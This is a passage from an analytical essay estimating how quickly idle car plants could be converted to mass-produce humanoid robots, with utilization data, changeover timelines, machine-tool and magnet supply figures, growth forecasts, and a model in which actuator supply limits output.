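Other estimates for Europe are close once you account for their definitions. S&P Global Mobility (2026) found that the European plants of a dozen long-established carmakers averaged 68% utilization in 2020–2025, down from 79% over the previous two decades. It defines capacity as what plants can make in normal shifts without overtime, which gives a higher percentage. Jiménez (2026), in *El 42% de la capacidad industrial del automóvil europeo en riesgo*, reports that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal considers 42% of European capacity underused and at risk of closure. That 42% is close to the 41% unused in BCG's figures, but it includes the slack that every carmaker needs.

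Estimates for China differ more. Its factories could make 55.5 million vehicles a year and used 49.5% of that capacity in 2024, according to Gasgoo data in TechCentral's *China's car factories run cold as price war masks deep overcapacity* (2025). Running at 80% would have added about 17 million vehicles. In government statistics, car manufacturing ran at 66.2% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026). The official category includes parts makers but omits small firms, and some of the smallest carmakers lowered Gasgoo's average.

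Both sets of figures show plenty of spare capacity, and the official utilization rate is falling. It was 73.3% a year earlier (Trading Economics, *China Industrial Capacity Usage at Over 2-Year Low*) and 70.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (MarkLines, *China's automotive manufacturing capacity utilization rate reaches 70.8% in Q2 2026*). The third-quarter rate was the lowest in ten quarters (Caixin, *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1% 汽车制造业创10个季度以来最低*, 2026).

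In the United States, only General Motors, Ford and Stellantis have enough spare capacity to raise production meaningfully, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Production Pivots*. So a robot maker looking for an idle American car plant would have few owners to approach.

Much of the spare capacity is also hard to use because it is spread across plants that still make cars. A single European carmaker can run some plants at 23% of capacity and others at more than 100%. Before a half-used plant can make robots, its car production has to move to another plant, which may need retooling. Trade barriers limit how much production carmakers can move between regions.

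Temporary stoppages do not free a plant either. Stellantis was preparing more of them across Europe in late 2026 because of weak demand (Vimal, 2026, *Stellantis plans further European factory halts amid rising competition*), but it will want those lines back if sales recover. A permanent closure is more useful. Ford, for example, will stop making vehicles in Cologne in June 2028 (Leggett, 2026, *Ford to end vehicle production at Cologne in June 2028*). But robot makers may have to compete with carmakers for such sites. The Chinese carmaker Geely has agreed to take over part of a Ford factory in Spain (Vimal, 2026, *Geely to take over idle Ford assembly line in Spain*).

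Some owners of idle plants are already looking at robots. The consulting firm AlixPartners (2026) finds that weak sales are pushing car companies towards humanoid robotics, defence and energy storage, but many lack the manufacturing scale and setup these fields require. Where a company's products and know-how do carry over, it expects certification and access to customers to be the biggest constraints.

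### How long a changeover takes

Switching a plant to a new car model can take only weeks if most of the equipment stays. Around 2009, Ford installed a flexible body shop at its Kentucky Truck plant in about seven weeks, according to the trade magazine Assembly. Ford already owned the equipment and shipped it from an idle plant in Virginia.

Ford's Louisville Assembly Plant is a better guide to robot conversion, because Ford emptied it before installing new equipment. The 8 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière give for Louisville was the planned length of the closure, according to the local broadcaster WDRB. Production stopped in late 2025, and by February 2026 only the shell of the building remained. Crews removed nearly 25,000 tons of scrap, poured 230,000 square feet of concrete and installed 17,000 feet of conveyor, according to Ford (2026).

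The physical work went roughly to plan. In August 2026 the car news site InsideEVs reported that the $2 billion retooling was complete, less than a year after the old models ended. But Ford does not expect to build prototypes from production parts until early 2027, or trucks for customers until later that year. The gap between the last old vehicle and the first new one for a customer will be roughly 16 to 24 months. Fremont's five and a half months is not directly comparable, because that period ended with robots that Tesla mostly keeps for itself.

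Gear and screw factories need more specialised machines than an assembly line does. A reasonable planning assumption is that a gear grinder built to order takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Standard machines can come sooner. According to AMT, the US machine-tool association, equipment that American factories ordered in 2025 was due to start arriving in the first quarter of 2026. An advertisement in the trade magazine Gear Technology offers a gear grinder from stock, but a factory that needs hundreds would soon exhaust any dealer's inventory.

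A new component plant also can't make finished parts until every machine in the sequence has arrived. EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts* describes a process for roller-screw nuts in which grinding comes after the lathes and the furnace. If the grinder arrives six months late, the plant can only stockpile unfinished nuts.

Machine makers have begun to design machines for making robot parts. Gleason's *80PS* (2026) describes a machine that cuts small internal and external gears for strain-wave, planetary and cycloidal reducers. The machine combines several cutting methods, so a plant could order one type of machine where it might otherwise need two or three.

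World production of machine tools sets a broader limit. China made about €30 billion of them in 2025, or 37% of the world total, according to the German builders' association, VDW (2026), so the total was about €80 billion. German makers should have room for more orders, since VDW's *Key Figures of the German Machine Tool Industry* (2026) reports low demand and a significant fall in production.

Roland Berger forecasts that body actuators will cost $4,000 per robot, so the actuators for 90 million robots a year would be worth $360 billion. Davidson and Hadshar use an American ratio of about $2 of plant and equipment for each $1 of yearly value added, which implies about $720 billion of capital to make them. If machine tools were a third of that, they would cost $240 billion, which is roughly more than two and a half years of the world's machine-tool output. The tools for 15 million robots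 a year would take only about five months of that output, though the few makers of precision grinders would have to supply a disproportionate share.

Existing machines could fill much of the gap. If machine tools last 15 years on average, the world's factories have roughly €1.2 trillion of them at current prices. Making actuators for 90 million robots would then occupy about a sixth of that stock. This is one of the strongest arguments for conversion. It applies only to machines that are precise enough to make the parts, but there are many of these.

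### Three timetables to a billion

Todd thought converted car factories could reach a billion robots a year "perhaps in under five years". His lower bound for growth in robot production was 30% a year, a rate many large companies have sustained. Starting from about 55,000 robots in 2026, production growing at that rate would take 37 years to reach a billion a year. He guessed that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

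Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave two guesses in reply to Todd. If people ran the expansion with wartime urgency and without advanced AI, output might grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. If superintelligent AI directed every step and governments waived most of the rules, the same growth would take about a year. He found it easier to imagine the second case taking less than a year than more.

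Kokotajlo based the tenfold rate on American combat aircraft production in the Second World War. He thought output had risen about tenfold within one or two years before growth slowed to roughly a doubling each year. Todd conceded that even wartime industry had not sustained tenfold growth for five years.

Davidson and Hadshar start from the time robots would take to double their own number. They base one estimate on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the productivity would earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover its $100,000 price in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry. Cheap AI labour might then halve the time, so the first doubling would take about a year or less.

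Their other method, which uses the value of existing plant and equipment, also gives a doubling time of about a year. Yet they conclude that early doubling times will probably be "on the order of a few years". They do not explain why they chose the longer time, and the choice makes a large difference. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, because experience makes robots cheaper. The table assumes that this happens every three doublings, and that yearly output grows as fast as the population.

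| Time for each of the first three doublings | Time from 55,000 robots a year to a billion |
|---|---|
| 1 year | About 6 years |
| 3 years | About 17 years |

Even the shorter time is several times longer than Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence. It also starts only when robots can do nearly all the work of making robots, which they can't yet. Converted car plants would help most before then, while people still do much of the work.

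### What AI could speed up

One reason to expect a large speed-up is that much of a factory project consists of planning and correcting mistakes. AI could test thousands of designs in simulation and reschedule suppliers whenever a part ran late. Some of Ford's Louisville workers have spent months at a centre in Michigan learning a new assembly method, and AI coaching of the kind Shulman described might shorten the training considerably. On a new line, AI could find within minutes which tool had misaligned a part.

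Differences in construction speed between countries support this argument. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. It used ordinary machines and human managers, so better organisation and faster approvals must account for much of its lead over Western projects. AI might bring Western projects close to Chinese speed without new manufacturing technology.

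Physical processes are harder to speed up. New concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, and heat-treated parts must stay in the furnace for a set time. AI could help machine-tool makers plan their work, but they would still need castings, bearings and skilled fitters to build more grinders. Durability tests are slower still. A robot that works around the clock for three years runs for about 26,000 hours. Engineers can test many robots at once under heavier loads, but some faults, such as ageing grease or stretching tendons, may appear only after months of normal use.

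AI might find ways around these delays. It could choose pressed gears that need no grinding, or put robots into service before the tests finished and replace parts as they failed. Buyers might accept the failures if a robot paid for itself in months. But one weak knee design could disable millions of robots at once, and the replacement parts would have to come from the same overstretched suppliers.

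A simple formula shows how much the slow steps matter:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share AI cannot shorten + share AI can shorten ÷ speed-up of that share)

If AI makes half of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. An 18-month changeover would still take ten months. AI would have to make almost 90% of the work ten times faster to cut Kokotajlo's five years to one.

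That seems too optimistic for the first year. If new grinders take a year or more to arrive, most of that year's robots must be made with existing machines. Today's supply of reducers could equip about 500,000 robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed workers to produce up to ten times as much across the economy, but even that gain on the same machines would equip only 5 million. To reach a billion in a year, AI would need to redesign the robot around machines that other industries already own, or invent a much faster way of making its parts. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could do such things, and we can't rule that out based on past factory projects.

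### A model with three limits

Yearly robot output cannot exceed what the converted car capacity, the actuator supply or the magnet supply allows. A simple model therefore takes the smallest of three numbers:

- share of car capacity converted × 90 million × robots per car
- actuator supply ÷ actuators per robot
- magnet supply ÷ magnet mass per robot

All three cases assume a robot with 28 actuators in its body, not counting any in its very simple hands. The present supply of reducers is enough for 500,000 robots a year, so the model sets the present actuator supply at 14 million a year. It measures magnets by their neodymium and praseodymium content, and assumes that each robot contains 0.92 kg of these metals and that the present world supply is 87,000 tonnes a year.

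In this scenario, set around 2030, carmakers convert only their idle plants and keep making as many cars as before. The spare capacity is enough for 40 million vehicles, or 44% of the 90 million base, and each car's worth of capacity yields one robot. Actuator supply grows fourfold, in line with suppliers' existing plans for reducers, and robot makers get a tenth of today's magnet metal.

**Half the industry after five years.** Each car given up again yields one robot. Actuator supply grows thirtyfold, the most that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a surge in demand. The supply of magnet metal grows by half. Robots get a quarter of that supply, which is slightly more than giving up half the world's vehicle production would probably free.

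**The whole industry after five years, with large AI speed-ups.** This scenario assumes that robots become cheap enough to reach Todd's figure of 9.4 robots per car. Suppliers make one robot actuator for each of the 40 motors they now put in a car, and gear production keeps pace. Magnet metal supply triples in five years, although doubling took about ten years in the past, and half of the supply goes to robots.

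| | Idle plants only | Half the industry | Whole industry with AI speed-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 90 million vehicles (assumed) | 44% | 50% | 100% |
| Robots per car (assumed) | 1 | 1 | 9.4 |
| **Limit from car capacity** | 40 million | 45 million | 846 million |
| Actuators a year (assumed) | 56 million | 420 million | 3.6 billion |
| **Limit from actuators** | 2 million | 15 million | 129 million |
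| Magnet metal for robots (assumed) | 8,700 t | 32,600 t | 130,500 t |
| **Limit from magnets** | 9.5 million | 35 million | 142 million |
| **Robots a year** | **2 million** | **15 million** | **129 million** |

Actuator production limits robot output in every case. If robot makers used only idle plants, they would need a twentieth of the spare car capacity, or about ten plants of average European size. Even the 15 million robots in the middle case would fit within today's idle capacity at one robot per car. So closing busy car lines would raise robot output only if it freed people, machines or materials for making actuators.

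The results are sensitive to the robot's design. With hands as complex as Optimus's, each robot would need 78 actuators, and output would fall to about 0.7 million, 5 million and 46 million in the three cases. These figures are rough because finger actuators come from different suppliers.

The case with AI speed-ups depends most on guesswork. If each car's worth of capacity still yielded only one robot, car plants would limit output to 90 million robots a year. If AI raised actuator production tenfold, magnets would limit output to 142 million. Highly geared robots that used mostly ferrite magnets would need only about 0.11 kg of neodymium and praseodymium each, which would raise the magnet limit above a billion. With both changes, car capacity would limit output to 846 million.
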